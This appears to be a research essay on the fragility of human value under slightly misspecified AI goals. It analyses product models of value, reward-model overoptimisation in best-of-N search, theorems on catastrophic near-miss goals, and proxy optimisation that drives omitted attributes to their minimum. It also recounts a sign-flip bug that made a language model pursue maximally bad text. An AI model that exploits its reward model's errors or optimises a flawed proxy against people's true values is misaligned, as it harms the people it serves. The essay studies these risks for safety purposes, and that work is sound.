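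The evidence on experience machines has a similar gap. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020 show that, of the 1,642 philosophers who answered whether they would enter one, 77% said no or leaned that way, and 13% said yes. This strongly supports the view that contact with reality matters. But a philosopher who turns down the machine has only said that real life is better. She might still think life in the machine is worth living, or even worth 80% as much as a real one.

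The existential reading can hold despite much of this disagreement, because it needs only one of the three cases. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, may see nothing wrong with repeating the most pleasant moment, or with pleasant feelings that aren't about anything real. But she would see no value in a universe without consciousness, because it contains no pleasure. Someone who thinks knowledge and friendship are good in themselves may be less sure about consciousness but will condemn the experience machines. To reject all three cases, someone would need a more unusual view, such as that unconscious machines that get what they want are as valuable as happy people.

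### How values combine

A future with everything people care about except variety could be worth nothing, or only slightly less than the best future, depending on how the parts of human value combine.

Suppose there are five values, each scored from 0 to 1, and they add up with equal weights. A future that scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth keeps 80% of the possible value, so losing one value cannot destroy all of it. Yudkowsky's verdicts hold only if each critical value is something like a precondition for the others, so that discoveries are worth little if nobody enjoys them, and enjoyment is worth little if the discoveries are fake.

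The simplest formula with this property is the product that Moorhouse and MacAskill use for the value of the future in *No Easy Eutopia*:

$$V = x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_N$$

where each factor $x_i$ is drawn independently and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors might be such things as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future can do well on average and still be nearly worthless. Their footnotes give the example of six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021.

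As $N$ grows, the average score stays at a half while the expected value of the future falls as $2^{-N}$. For $N = 5$ they report an expected value of about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile, better than three quarters of the others, is worth only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. In this model only about 1.5% of futures reach even half of that 0.48. (Elsewhere in the essay they define the "best feasible" future by the 99.99th percentile, which would be about 0.64. Only 0.6% of futures reach half of that.)

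These numbers come from a distribution over futures, not over near-miss goals, so they are weaker support for the almost-all reading than they seem. A factor drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 is as likely to land below 0.1 as above 0.9. That might be a fair picture of a civilisation that isn't trying to get any of the factors right, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say they are asking about futures without serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcomes. An AI with a nearly correct goal would be such an effort. Its factors would presumably cluster near 1, perhaps with an occasional disaster, and we can't use the uniform distribution to estimate how often those disasters would happen.

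We can keep the product and put small departures through it instead:

| What goes wrong | Value left with 5 factors | Value left with 50 factors |
|---|---|---|
| One factor is 5% low | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Every factor is 5% low | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| One factor is at zero | 0 | 0 |

The number of factors doesn't affect the top row, where one small shortfall removes little of the value, or the bottom row, where one missing factor removes all of it. The middle row is $0.95^N$, so it depends heavily on the number of independent factors. To keep half the value, an AI with the same shortfall on every factor can be 13% low if there are 5 factors, but only 1.4% low if there are 50. Someone who believes value is a product of very many factors can therefore argue for the almost-all reading without assuming that any value is left out. This argument requires the errors to be spread widely across the factors,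 and nobody has a good way to count the factors.

### From a wrong weight to a wrong future

The table shows the damage from an outcome in which a factor ends up 5% low. But an AI's error is in its goal, and a small error in a goal can lead to a large shortfall, a small one or none.

Suppose an AI gives a weight of 0.9 to the true values and 0.1 to something else, say beautiful crystals. It controls a fixed stock of resources and puts a share $h$ into what people value and the rest, $1-h$, into crystals. If both are linear in resources, so that twice the resources always produce twice as much, and both are equally cheap, the AI maximises

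$$0.9\,h + 0.1\,(1-h)$$

An AI scores each unit of resources 0.9 if it goes to human values and 0.1 if it goes to crystals. The AI therefore puts everything into human values, and nothing is lost even though its goal is 10% wrong.

If crystals took a tenth of the resources to make, a unit of resources would produce ten times as many of them and score $10 \times 0.1 = 1$, which is more than 0.9. The AI would put everything into crystals, and everything that people value would be gone. The AI switches once a unit of resources produces more than nine times as many crystals as before, and at that point the loss jumps from zero to total.

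Logarithmic returns give a third result. Here each doubling of resources adds the same amount, so the first few units matter much more than later ones. The AI maximises

$$0.9 \ln h + 0.1 \ln(1-h)$$

and the best choice is $h = 0.9$. Resources split 90 to 10. Making crystals ten times cheaper only adds a constant, $0.1 \ln 10$, to every option, so the split stays where it was.

| How the AI's goal responds to resources | Share for human values, crystals equally cheap | Share for human values, crystals ten times cheaper |
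|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 0% |
| Logarithmic | 90% | 90% |

The same "90% right" goal can be harmless, mildly wasteful or ruinous, depending on how many resources each valued thing requires and how its value increases with more resources. We can therefore infer little from the percentage alone.

In some realistic cases, the wrong thing may well take fewer resources to produce. For example, it probably takes fewer resources to produce the feeling of having helped a friend than to produce a friend and some help. If an AI values the feeling a little for its own sake, and its returns are linear, it could shift from real goods to counterfeits for the same reason that the other AI switched to crystals. The experience-machine case could then arise even if the AI values reality, as long as it gives reality too little weight to make up for the extra resources that real goods require.

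Logarithmic returns also lead to a milder version of the product model, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Suppose human value is the product of five factors, each proportional to the resources spent on it, so the best plan gives each factor a fifth. An AI that shares this structure but has the wrong weights will divide its resources in proportion to those weights. If it gives one factor half the proper weight, that factor gets 11% of the resources and the others get 22% each, which still achieves 85% of the best possible value. At a tenth of the proper weight, 27% of the value is left, and at zero weight, none is.

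Grace's distinction between leaving a value out and getting it slightly wrong therefore matters a great deal in this model. When value is a product, every factor is indispensable, but an AI that knows this has a strong reason not to let any factor run low. The danger is greatest when human value is a product and the AI treats it as a sum. With five factors that take the same resources per unit and have linear returns, such an AI would put everything into the factor with the highest weight, even if it led by only 1%, and the product would be zero.

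### Fussy and easygoing moral views

Each example so far has assumed a true value function that suited it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask what plausible moral views are like. They call a view fussy if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close in value to the best feasible one, and easygoing if it counts a wide range. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and call a future mostly great if it scores above 0.5. As a rough guide, a view is fussy if fewer than 1% of futures would be mostly great by its standard, assuming nobody makes a more serious effort than people do today to promote the best outcomes.

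A score of 0.5 is more demanding than it sounds, because Moorhouse and MacAskill define it by gambles. A future scores below 0.5 if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than that future for certain. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free, with no war and very little suffering. Most people would not swap this utopia for the coin toss, which suggests that the common-sense view is easy to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views that hold up under scrutiny are harder to satisfy.

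They begin with views on which value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. They also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others, as the best experiences seem to be far better than ordinary ones. Even a society that used every galaxy would therefore have to devote most of its resources to almost exactly the right thing to achieve most of the possible value.

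Other views put a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Over such a small range a curve is nearly a straight line, so the view becomes as fussy as the linear ones. If the ceiling applies only to the difference that humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. One option is to limit the goods and the bads separately, then subtract. A single star system of bad things among $10^{22}$ good ones can then prevent a mostly great future. The other option is to subtract the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling. This produces an easygoing view, but one with odd consequences. For example, if a million galaxies of good things exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad ones, adding one common-sense utopia around a single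 star could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, a civilisation that drifts will very probably miss most of the value it could have achieved. Whether the same is true of an AI with a nearly correct goal depends on the view of value and on the error. On a linear view, an AI that uses 95% of all resources perfectly and wastes the rest still achieves 95% of the possible value. The loss may be much larger if the AI has a slightly flawed idea of the best use of resources and copies the flaw across 20 billion galaxies. How much larger depends on how steeply value falls off near the best use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the vast majority of possible uses are worth essentially nothing, but that could be true whether the uses close to the best are worth a lot or very little.

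The view that limits goods and bads separately comes closest to implying that almost every near miss is disastrous. Suppose $n$ star systems' worth of good things have a value of $n/(n+1)$, and the same amount of bad things has a value of $-n/(n+1)$. One good star system then has half the maximum value. If an AI fills $10^{22}$ star systems with good things but lets 99 of them go bad, the total value is about $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, hardly better than extinction, even though the error rate is only about one in $10^{20}$. On this view, any error in an AI's values that leads it to tolerate a little suffering could lose nearly all the value, while one that leads it to leave half the stars empty would lose almost none.

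## What counts as a small departure

An AI that lets 99 star systems out of $10^{22}$ go bad is almost perfectly accurate if we count star systems. But on the view that limits goods and bads separately, the resulting future is worth about 0.01 and the AI values it at about 1, so the error is huge if we measure it in value. Whether the AI's goal was a near miss therefore depends on how we measure closeness, and so does whether the existential and almost-all readings are true.

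### A cap on every error

The strictest common measure is uniform closeness, which requires $f$ and $g$ to differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every outcome. Let $x_f$ be the best outcome by the true value function and $x_g$ the best by the AI's. Then

$$f(x_g) \;\geq\; g(x_g) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; g(x_f) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; f(x_f) - 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the cap on errors, and the middle one holds because $x_g$ is the AI's favourite. So the AI loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however powerful it is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) prove the same bound in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* for an AI that chooses between plans with uncertain results.

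At the railway junction, where the best outcome scores 0.9 and the crash 0, a cap below 0.45 rules out a crash. With a cap below 0.1, the AI always picks the outcome people like best. In general, if ruin means losing at least $L$, a cap below $L/2$ rules out ruinous goals. Under such a cap, the existential reading is false, and so is the almost-all reading for every distribution over departures.

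A similar bound holds for an AI that earns reward at each time step. If its reward function is off by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, it loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of reward per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of at most 0.001 per step, it could lose 2,000 over a million steps, or 0.2% of the most it could have earned.

The bound is informative only if the scores are on a sensible scale. Doubling all of an AI's scores changes none of its choices but would count as a large error, so Sienicki and Sienicki require a "justified common scale". The scale also determines how much a loss of $2\varepsilon$ matters. Suppose the worst possible suffering scores 0, the best possible future scores 1, and extinction scores 0.99 because it is so much better than the worst suffering. Capping errors at 0.005 still allows a loss of 0.01, which is the difference between the best future and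 extinction.

Uniform closeness is also harder to achieve than it sounds. The AI described earlier gives a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to crystals. If crystals take as many resources to make as the things people value, its scores are never off by more than 0.1. But if crystals take only a tenth of the resources, then with the same weights a universe full of crystals scores 1 for the AI and 0 for people, the largest error possible on that scale.

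### Minus signs and dials

Description length and uniform closeness give very different results. The reversed goal from *Formalizing the fragility of values* is close to the true goal in description length, because the two differ only by a minus sign. They are far apart by uniform closeness, because if scores run from −1 to 1, they differ by 2 on the best and worst outcomes.

A sign flip of this kind has happened on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug at OpenAI that flipped the sign of the reward while researchers were training a language model to write text that people rated highly. That alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the model close to natural language, so the model kept writing fluently while learning to produce text that would be rated low. The human raters had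 been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. By the researchers' account, one flipped sign would usually have been fairly harmless, but the second made the output "maximally bad", a result that counting the edits would not have predicted.

By this measure the existential reading is true, but the share of ruinous edits depends on the form of the description. Suppose human value is a sum of a thousand equally important terms, each of which an AI can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Flipping the sign of one term leaves the total 0.2% below its maximum, while flipping the sign of the whole sum gives the worst total. Only one of these 1,001 sign flips is ruinous, so the almost-all reading is false for this kind of error. But if value is a product of a thousand factors, the almost-all reading is true, because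 flipping the sign of any one factor flips the sign of the product, which makes every such edit ruinous.

Some alignment researchers would guard against sign errors by limiting what an early AI knows about terrible outcomes. If its training examples label death and everything worse than death simply as "bad", a flipped sign may still be lethal, but it is less likely to make the AI pursue the worst possible outcome. The same coding error then does less damage because the goal contains less detail.

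Marklund and colleagues also count bits, in their case the bits of information that the AI's reward function carries about the true one, and they warn about objectives that carry too few. But carrying many bits isn't enough to make an objective safe. A reward function that reverses the true one carries all the information about it, because flipping the sign back recovers the original.

Small errors look much safer if we describe a goal by continuous parameters and the loss forms a smooth bowl around the best setting (a convex function), as it did for the single dial. How much they cost depends on how steep the bowl is and how many parameters there are. Suppose there are many dials, and value is

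$$f(x) = 1 - c\sum_i (x_i - a_i)^2$$

If $c = 1$, setting a hundred dials wrong by 0.1 each loses 1, which is all of the value, and if $c = 100$, setting a single dial wrong by 0.1 loses just as much. The loss still approaches zero as the errors shrink, but an error may have to be a thousandth rather than a tenth to count as small.

Without this kind of curvature, a small change in the weights can abruptly change the best outcome. When crystals take a tenth as many resources to make, the outcome loses no value if their weight is below one eleventh and all of its value if their weight is above that. If they took a millionth as many, the jump would come at a weight of about one in a million. Weights below that would still be safe, but nobody could count on training to produce one.

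### Small on average

Developers don't usually get to cap the error on every outcome. They can train a reward model, a learned stand-in for human judgment, until it is accurate on average over some sample. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how far this kind of closeness protects against a bad choice. A language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so $N$ is a simple measure of optimising power. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers, their bound on the loss has roughly the form

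$$\frac{A}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

where $A$ is larger when the language model rarely writes good answers. The first term falls as $N$ grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain a bad answer that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow at about the rate of the second term.

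Suppose one answer in 10,000 is disastrous and worth 0, but the reward model gives it a 1, the highest score of all. If the model scores every other answer correctly, its mean squared error is 0.0001, which looks excellent.

| Answers searched, $N$ | Chance that the reward model picks a disastrous answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

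The reward model is equally close to the truth on average in every row, but this closeness protects people only when the search is weak. With unlimited search, the existential reading, that value is fragile to some small errors, is true under this measure.

The almost-all reading can also be true. Imagine a million outcomes, of which the best is worth 0.9 and 99% are worth nothing. An AI scores all of them correctly except for 100 chosen at random, which it gives random scores between 0 and 1. It then picks the outcome with the highest score. The chance that none of the wrong scores exceeds 0.9 is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000, so the AI almost always picks an outcome it has misjudged, and about 99% of the time that outcome is worthless. Yet the disagreement rate, which Cross and colleagues use in their theorems, is only 0.01%. If every wrong score must be within 0.05 of the truth,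 the AI cannot lose more than 0.1, and the share of ruinous goals drops from about 99% to zero.

Average and uniform closeness are two ends of one scale. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses a "tilted" average of the squared error, which gives more weight to large errors as a parameter $\beta$ increases and approaches the square of the worst error as $\beta$ goes to infinity. The usual formula for such an average is

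$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta\,(f-g)^2}\right]$$

For the reward model with one disastrous answer in 10,000, this gives about 0.0001 when $\beta$ is close to 0, 0.12 when $\beta$ is 10, and 0.91 when $\beta$ is 100. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on rare mistakes, so the same reward model can look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on the $\beta$ we choose.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) object to squared error for a different reason. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a positive constant changes its squared error but none of its choices. They instead measure error by how often the reward model and the true reward rank two typical answers differently. They also measure success by the win rate, the share of comparisons the chosen answer wins, instead of the average true reward.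 Huang and colleagues (Adam Block is an author of both papers) had proved that picking the best of $N$ answers is suboptimal. With the new measures, it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor if $N$ is well chosen, though too large an $N$ still does harm.

The win rate is a reasonable way to compare chatbots, but it is a poor way to define catastrophe because it counts an answer that is slightly worse than the alternative the same as an answer that gets someone killed. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss of true reward, and whether value is fragile depends on that loss.

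### Which distance, and distance between what?

One commenter who replied to Katja Grace's objection thought the main problem was how to measure distance. He took the point of the fragility argument to be that "we don't even know what the relevant distance metric is", rather than that any distance from the truth loses everything. Two ideas of a good life may seem nearly identical to a person but be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, or the reverse. He added that value is fragile under many mathematically simple measures.

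Another commenter replied that simple rules for recognising speech or images would be fragile too, yet machine learning handles both tasks well because it learns which things are similar. The first commenter agreed that a system with rich enough data would probably learn roughly the human concept of a tree, but he didn't expect this to carry over to values. He argued that people mostly agree about what a tree is, while their values depend partly on situations that will never occur.

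By the end they had found a deeper disagreement. One was predicting what training would probably produce, and the other wanted a guarantee, as an engineer would before building the world's largest bridge. A single ruinous goal that passes the safety test rules out a guarantee, so the existential reading is enough to worry anyone who wants one, but it is little help in predicting what training will probably produce.

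A reviewer of the same debate argued that the participants had left out what happens between the error and the outcome. On this account, fragility is how much the value of the outcome changes when the motives of whoever shapes the future change in particular ways, given how the rest of the system behaves. The same flawed goal may be disastrous in an AI that maximises it and tolerable in a milder optimiser. For example, a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. If it picks from the top 1% of the answers in the table's example, the chance of a disastrous answer is about 1%, however many answers it searches. A maximiser with the same reward model and 100,000 answers almost always chooses a disastrous one.

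The first commenter preferred to define a small departure without referring to the AI's behaviour, and to measure distance differently in each scenario. If one AI takes over suddenly, the relevant distance might depend on what that AI regards as similar. If many AI-run companies compete, two outcomes might be close when they are equally profitable. Leaving out the AI's behaviour makes the question easier to study on its own, though the answer can still differ between scenarios.

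The size of an error also depends on whether we measure it in the training or in the resulting goal. Most of the examples so far change the final goal directly, but developers change it indirectly, through the data, the raters' instructions or the training code. A small error in training can cause a large error in the goal, as when the OpenAI bug, a small slip in training code, reversed what the model was aiming for. Other small errors, such as changing one rating out of a million, might have no detectable effect. A large error in training can also change the goal only slightly.

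An AI might also start with a procedure instead of a finished list of values. It would use the procedure to work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further. MIRI called this indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and its remark about small differences in the makers' intentions concerned this case. It imagined two projects that both do this correctly, one of which has researchers who are "20% nicer and kinder" than the other's. MIRI hoped that the results would have about equal expected value, because both AIs would be deferring to idealised human judgment.

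This covers errors in the researchers' intentions but not errors in the procedure. As a toy model, suppose each round of reflection shrinks the AI's distance from the right answer to a fraction $r$ of what it was, but a flaw in the procedure adds a new error $b$. After many rounds the starting point no longer matters, and the remaining error is

$$\frac{b}{1-r}$$

If each round halves the distance, a starting error of 20% shrinks to 0.02% after ten rounds when $b$ is zero. If $b$ is 1%, the AI ends up 2% off, whatever its starting error. But if each round removes only 1% of the distance, the same $b$ eventually produces an error of 100%. Deferring to idealised judgment therefore makes value less fragile to errors in the makers' first guesses, but possibly much more fragile to mistakes about how to idealise.

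### What a developer can check

A developer can estimate the average error, the disagreement rate or the pairwise error by showing people a sample of outcomes and comparing their judgments with the AI's scores. These estimates are accurate only to the extent that people judge the samples correctly. She cannot count the edits between the AI's goal and the true value function, or measure the distance between their parameters, because nobody has a written copy of the true value function or knows its parameters.

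If she tests a million random outcomes and finds no serious errors, she can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about three in a million, but she can't conclude that there are none. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 configurations, and a million random tests would have a 39% chance of missing any particular one. With 300 switches, there are more configurations than atoms in the observable universe. If she knew that errors change slowly from one outcome to the next, she could estimate the errors between her test points, but ten test points along each of 100 dimensions would require $10^{100}$ tests.

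Sampling can't establish uniform closeness over all the outcomes a powerful AI could reach. An optimiser also doesn't pick from the untested outcomes at random. It looks for high scores, and some of the highest may be mistakes. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an error may seem small on tested examples but be much larger for the plans that optimisation finds.

A clean test is more useful when combined with a limit on optimisation. Suppose the developer can ensure that the AI makes no set of outcomes more than a thousand times as likely as it was in the test sample. If serious errors make up less than three in a million of that sample, the AI will produce one less than 0.3% of the time. If the AI can make outcomes a million times as likely, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 300%, so the test doesn't rule anything out.

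## Proofs that some close goal is catastrophic

A developer who can't check every outcome could still hope that a demanding enough test would rule out the worst goals. Cross and colleagues examine this hope with a scenario in which researchers can't make an AI's value function $g$ equal to the true one, $f$, but their training guarantees that $g$ passes some test of similarity to $f$. The researchers then deploy the AI, and its optimising power grows without limit.

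This assumption favors the researchers, since no real training method provides such a guarantee. The question is whether a catastrophic $g$ could still pass.

### Optimisers and catastrophes

The paper's definition of an optimiser includes the exponential rule from the railway example but is broader. An optimiser must change nothing at $k=0$ and never lower the expected score on $g$ as $k$ grows. In the limit, the expected score must reach the highest score available, and nearly all the probability must end up on outcomes that score close to that maximum. When scores are bounded above and below, as in all of the paper's theorems, these last two conditions are equivalent. An agent that jumps straight to its favourite outcome as soon as it has any power also counts as an optimiser.

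To define catastrophe, they set a ceiling $\eta$ on the human value that remains. A goal $g$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution that gives all outcomes a chance and for every optimiser,

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[f(x)] \leq \eta$$

If $\eta$ is the lowest value that $f$ can take, $g$ is called simply "catastrophic". This definition is hard to meet because the outcome must be bad under every optimiser. A goal that ends badly under only some optimisers doesn't count, so the existence of a catastrophic goal is a stronger result, but a goal that isn't catastrophic in this sense can still be dangerous.

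### A finite world

In the simplest version, the world has a finite set $X$ of possible outcomes, scored from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). The test limits the disagreement rate: $g$ may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\beta$ of the outcomes, each counted equally. Suppose that people don't value all outcomes the same and don't regard any of them as perfect, so $f$ is always below 1. Then a catastrophic goal that passes the test exists if and only if

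$$\beta \geq \frac{1}{|X|}$$

The railway junction has four outcomes, so the threshold there is 25%:

| Outcome | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proof uses the same construction for any finite world. The AI's goal copies the human scores everywhere except at the worst outcome, which gets a 1. No other outcome scores 1, so the worst outcome is the goal's only maximum, and every optimiser reaches it. The goal differs from the human scores at a single outcome, so it passes whenever the test allows one disagreement. The test can therefore exclude catastrophe only by allowing no disagreements, in which case only $f$ itself passes.

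For every $f$ of this kind, at least one goal that passes is catastrophic. The theorem doesn't cover the other goals that pass, many of which are harmless. For example, an AI that scored the crash at 0.5 would also disagree with people about one outcome in four, but it would send both trains straight on.

If people regard some outcomes as perfect, the threshold rises. Let $m$ be the number of perfect outcomes, and suppose $f$ takes at least three different values. A catastrophic goal then needs

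$$\beta \geq \frac{m+1}{|X|}$$

because the AI has to mark down every perfect outcome as well as raise the worst one. With a thousand perfect outcomes in a million, the test excludes catastrophic goals as long as it allows no more than a thousand disagreements.

Being easy to please protects people to some extent, but part of the apparent protection comes from the strict definition of catastrophe. Suppose that people scored "both trains go straight on" at 1 instead of 0.9, and that the AI gave its top score of 1 to both that outcome and the crash. Under the exponential rule, starting from equal chances, a very powerful AI would crash the trains half the time. But another optimiser would always choose the good outcome, so this goal isn't $\eta$-catastrophic for any ceiling. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that goals outside their definition can still lower human value, depending on the optimiser.

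### A continuous world

A world with finitely many outcomes at least has a threshold. In the paper's continuous version there isn't one. An outcome is now a point in $[0,1]^n$, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions are continuous and run all the way from 0 to 1. The test ignores differences up to a tolerance $\alpha$ and requires larger ones to be rare:

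$$P_{x \sim p_S}\big[\,|g(x)-f(x)| > \alpha\,\big] < \beta$$

Here $p_S$ is the distribution from which the researchers draw test cases. It may be any distribution with a probability density, so they can test some regions much more heavily than others. For every $f$, every such $p_S$, and every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1, some catastrophic $g$ passes.

If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the construction first trims $f$ so that no outcome scores above 0.995 or below 0.005. These changes are within the tolerance, so the test doesn't detect them, but the outcomes that people consider perfect no longer score 1. The construction then adds a narrow spike that rises to 1 at the worst outcome. It also adds a narrow dip to 0 somewhere else, but only so that $g$ covers the full range. If the spike is thin enough, the test cases will rarely land on it, but an unlimited optimiser will still find it.

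Perfect outcomes offer no protection here because of the trimming. In the finite test, marking down a perfect outcome counts as a disagreement, but with a tolerance, the AI can mark them all down slightly without this counting as disagreement.

Testing the worst outcome doesn't help much either. If the researchers test only that outcome, they rule out goals that are maximized there. But the spike can be right next to it, so $\eta$-catastrophic goals still exist for every $\eta$ above zero.

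Cross and colleagues say the spiked goal is "not particularly natural". They expect that if the test is strong, the most natural goals that pass it will be well aligned.

The spike seems unnatural because it is thin and because its peak is in the worst possible place. Thinness is less of an objection in a world with many dimensions. In a 100-dimensional unit cube, a ball of radius 0.5 around the centre touches every face but fills only about $2 \times 10^{-70}$ of the volume. A goal could be wrong throughout that ball, rising gently towards a false peak in the middle, and tests drawn uniformly from the cube would almost never find the error.

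The position of the peak is harder to justify, because the theorem gives no reason why a goal learned from human judgements would rise towards the outcome people like least. A less extreme catastrophe requires less bad luck, since the peak can be at any outcome worth less than $\eta$, but how often training would put one there depends on the distribution over departures.

### Every goal that leaves something out

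An older theorem, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), has a much stronger quantifier. The paper describes the world by a list of attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is better but uses more of a limited supply of resources, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. A robot maximizes a goal that mentions only some of the attributes.

They first prove that if the world reaches a stable state, every attribute missing from the robot's objective ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could score better by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to improve an attribute in its objective, so the world would not yet be stable.

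This need not be a disaster. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Human value is $x+y$, and the resource limit is $2^x+2^y \leq 20$. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If beauty can't fall below 0, a robot whose goal includes only happiness chooses 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This is 64% of the best total, and people who started with 2 of each would be slightly better off than before.

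The result changes if beauty can fall further:

| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness the robot achieves | Total human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

From the top row to the bottom, the robot gives up 100 of beauty to gain only 0.07 of happiness, because it places no value on beauty.

The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalises this pattern. It requires a condition called compactness: for any level of human value, the affordable worlds that reach this level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either unaffordable or bad. This tends to be true when each attribute matters less, or costs more, the more of it there is. Let $\hat U$ be any continuous goal that omits at least one attribute and increases in all the others, let $k$ be any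 omitted attribute, and let $b_k$ be its lowest possible level. Then

$$\forall u\;\; \forall \hat U\;\; \forall k\;\; \exists B:\quad b_k < B \;\Rightarrow\; \text{human value ends at or below } u$$

For any value $u$, however low, optimising a goal that omits even one attribute in a thousand will drive human value down to $u$, provided that the omitted attribute can get bad enough. This is true whichever attributes the goal includes and whatever route the robot takes.

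The theorem covers every omission that meets its conditions, which is the kind of universal claim the almost-all reading requires. If all of a developer's likely errors are omissions and the other conditions hold, then all of those errors are catastrophic, and we need no further assumptions about how likely each one is. But if training mostly distorts values and seldom omits them, as Katja Grace expects, the theorem covers few of the errors that matter.

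It also assumes that nobody changes the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the outcome is better if the robot has to leave the unmentioned attributes as they are, because any gain on its goal is then a real gain. Under further assumptions, people can steer the world to the best feasible state by repeatedly updating the robot's goal to mention the attributes that currently matter most and least. Neth doubts this is practical, since people usually choose an incomplete goal because they can't measure everything that matters.

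### Neth's objections

One of Neth's two complaints about compactness is that the condition is too weak to show that optimisation does any harm in a given world. Under the theorem, things would go badly if the lowest possible level were low enough, but in the real world it might not be. In the first row of the table, compactness holds, but the floor at zero prevents the bad outcome.

The other complaint is that compactness is too strong, because it rules out any true value function with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose we use an S-shaped curve to convert the total $x+y$ to a score between 0 and 1. People would still rank all worlds in the same order, and the robot would do the same things, but compactness would fail, so the theorem would no longer apply.

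His replacement, Actual Balance, is the assumption that some unmentioned attribute is currently above its lowest level, and that any feasible world with this attribute at its lowest level would be worse than the present one. Since the robot drives every unmentioned attribute to its lowest level, it must leave people worse off than when it started. The argument holds for any value function that ranks worlds in the right order, whether or not there is a limit on how bad things can get.

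Actual Balance seems plausible for many real cases. A university department that pursued only its number of publications, and let their significance fall to the minimum, would probably do worse research than it does today. But the conclusion is also weaker, because it is only that the future would be worse than the present. If people start with 3 of happiness and 3 of beauty, Actual Balance holds, and the robot lowers the total from 6 to 4.25, which is a real loss but hardly makes the future almost worthless. To show that the future would be almost worthless, someone would have to show that the missing attribute is one of Yudkowsky's critical ones.

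Neth also points out that leaving things out is only one way to simplify a goal. A goal could include every attribute but combine them too simply, such as by adding up $x$ and $y$ when their true weights differ. Or it could track something that people don't care about but that usually goes along with something they do.

### A complete list with the wrong trade-offs

The third test in Cross and colleagues covers goals that include every attribute humans value. As in the older model, human value increases with each of these attributes. Training guarantees that the AI's goal does too, so the goal can be wrong only in how it trades the attributes off against each other.

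The theorem depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. If the attributes can't grow without limit, an $\eta$-catastrophic goal of this kind exists if and only if some point on the frontier has a human value of $\eta$ or less.

Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both customer satisfaction and the number of meals it serves. Let $a$ be satisfaction and $b$ the number of meals, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the budget allows any combination with $a^2+b^2 \leq 1$. If people value $2a+b$, the best they can get is 2.24. An AI that reverses the weights and maximises $a+2b$ gets them 1.79, or 80% of the best. The worst point on the frontier is a restaurant that serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. People value this at 1, or 45% of the best, and by the theorem, some goal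 that increases with both attributes is highest at this point.

No such goal can do worse, because an AI that values both things will never pass up a chance to get more of one without losing any of the other. It won't, for example, close the restaurant. Half of this theorem therefore guarantees that if the list of attributes is complete, human value won't fall below its level at the worst point on the frontier.

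How much that floor is worth depends on how values combine. Suppose meals and satisfaction are worth little without each other, so people value the smaller of $a$ and $b$, plus a hundredth of their sum. Then the restaurant that satisfies nobody achieves only 1.4% of the best possible value, even though the AI cares about everything on the list.

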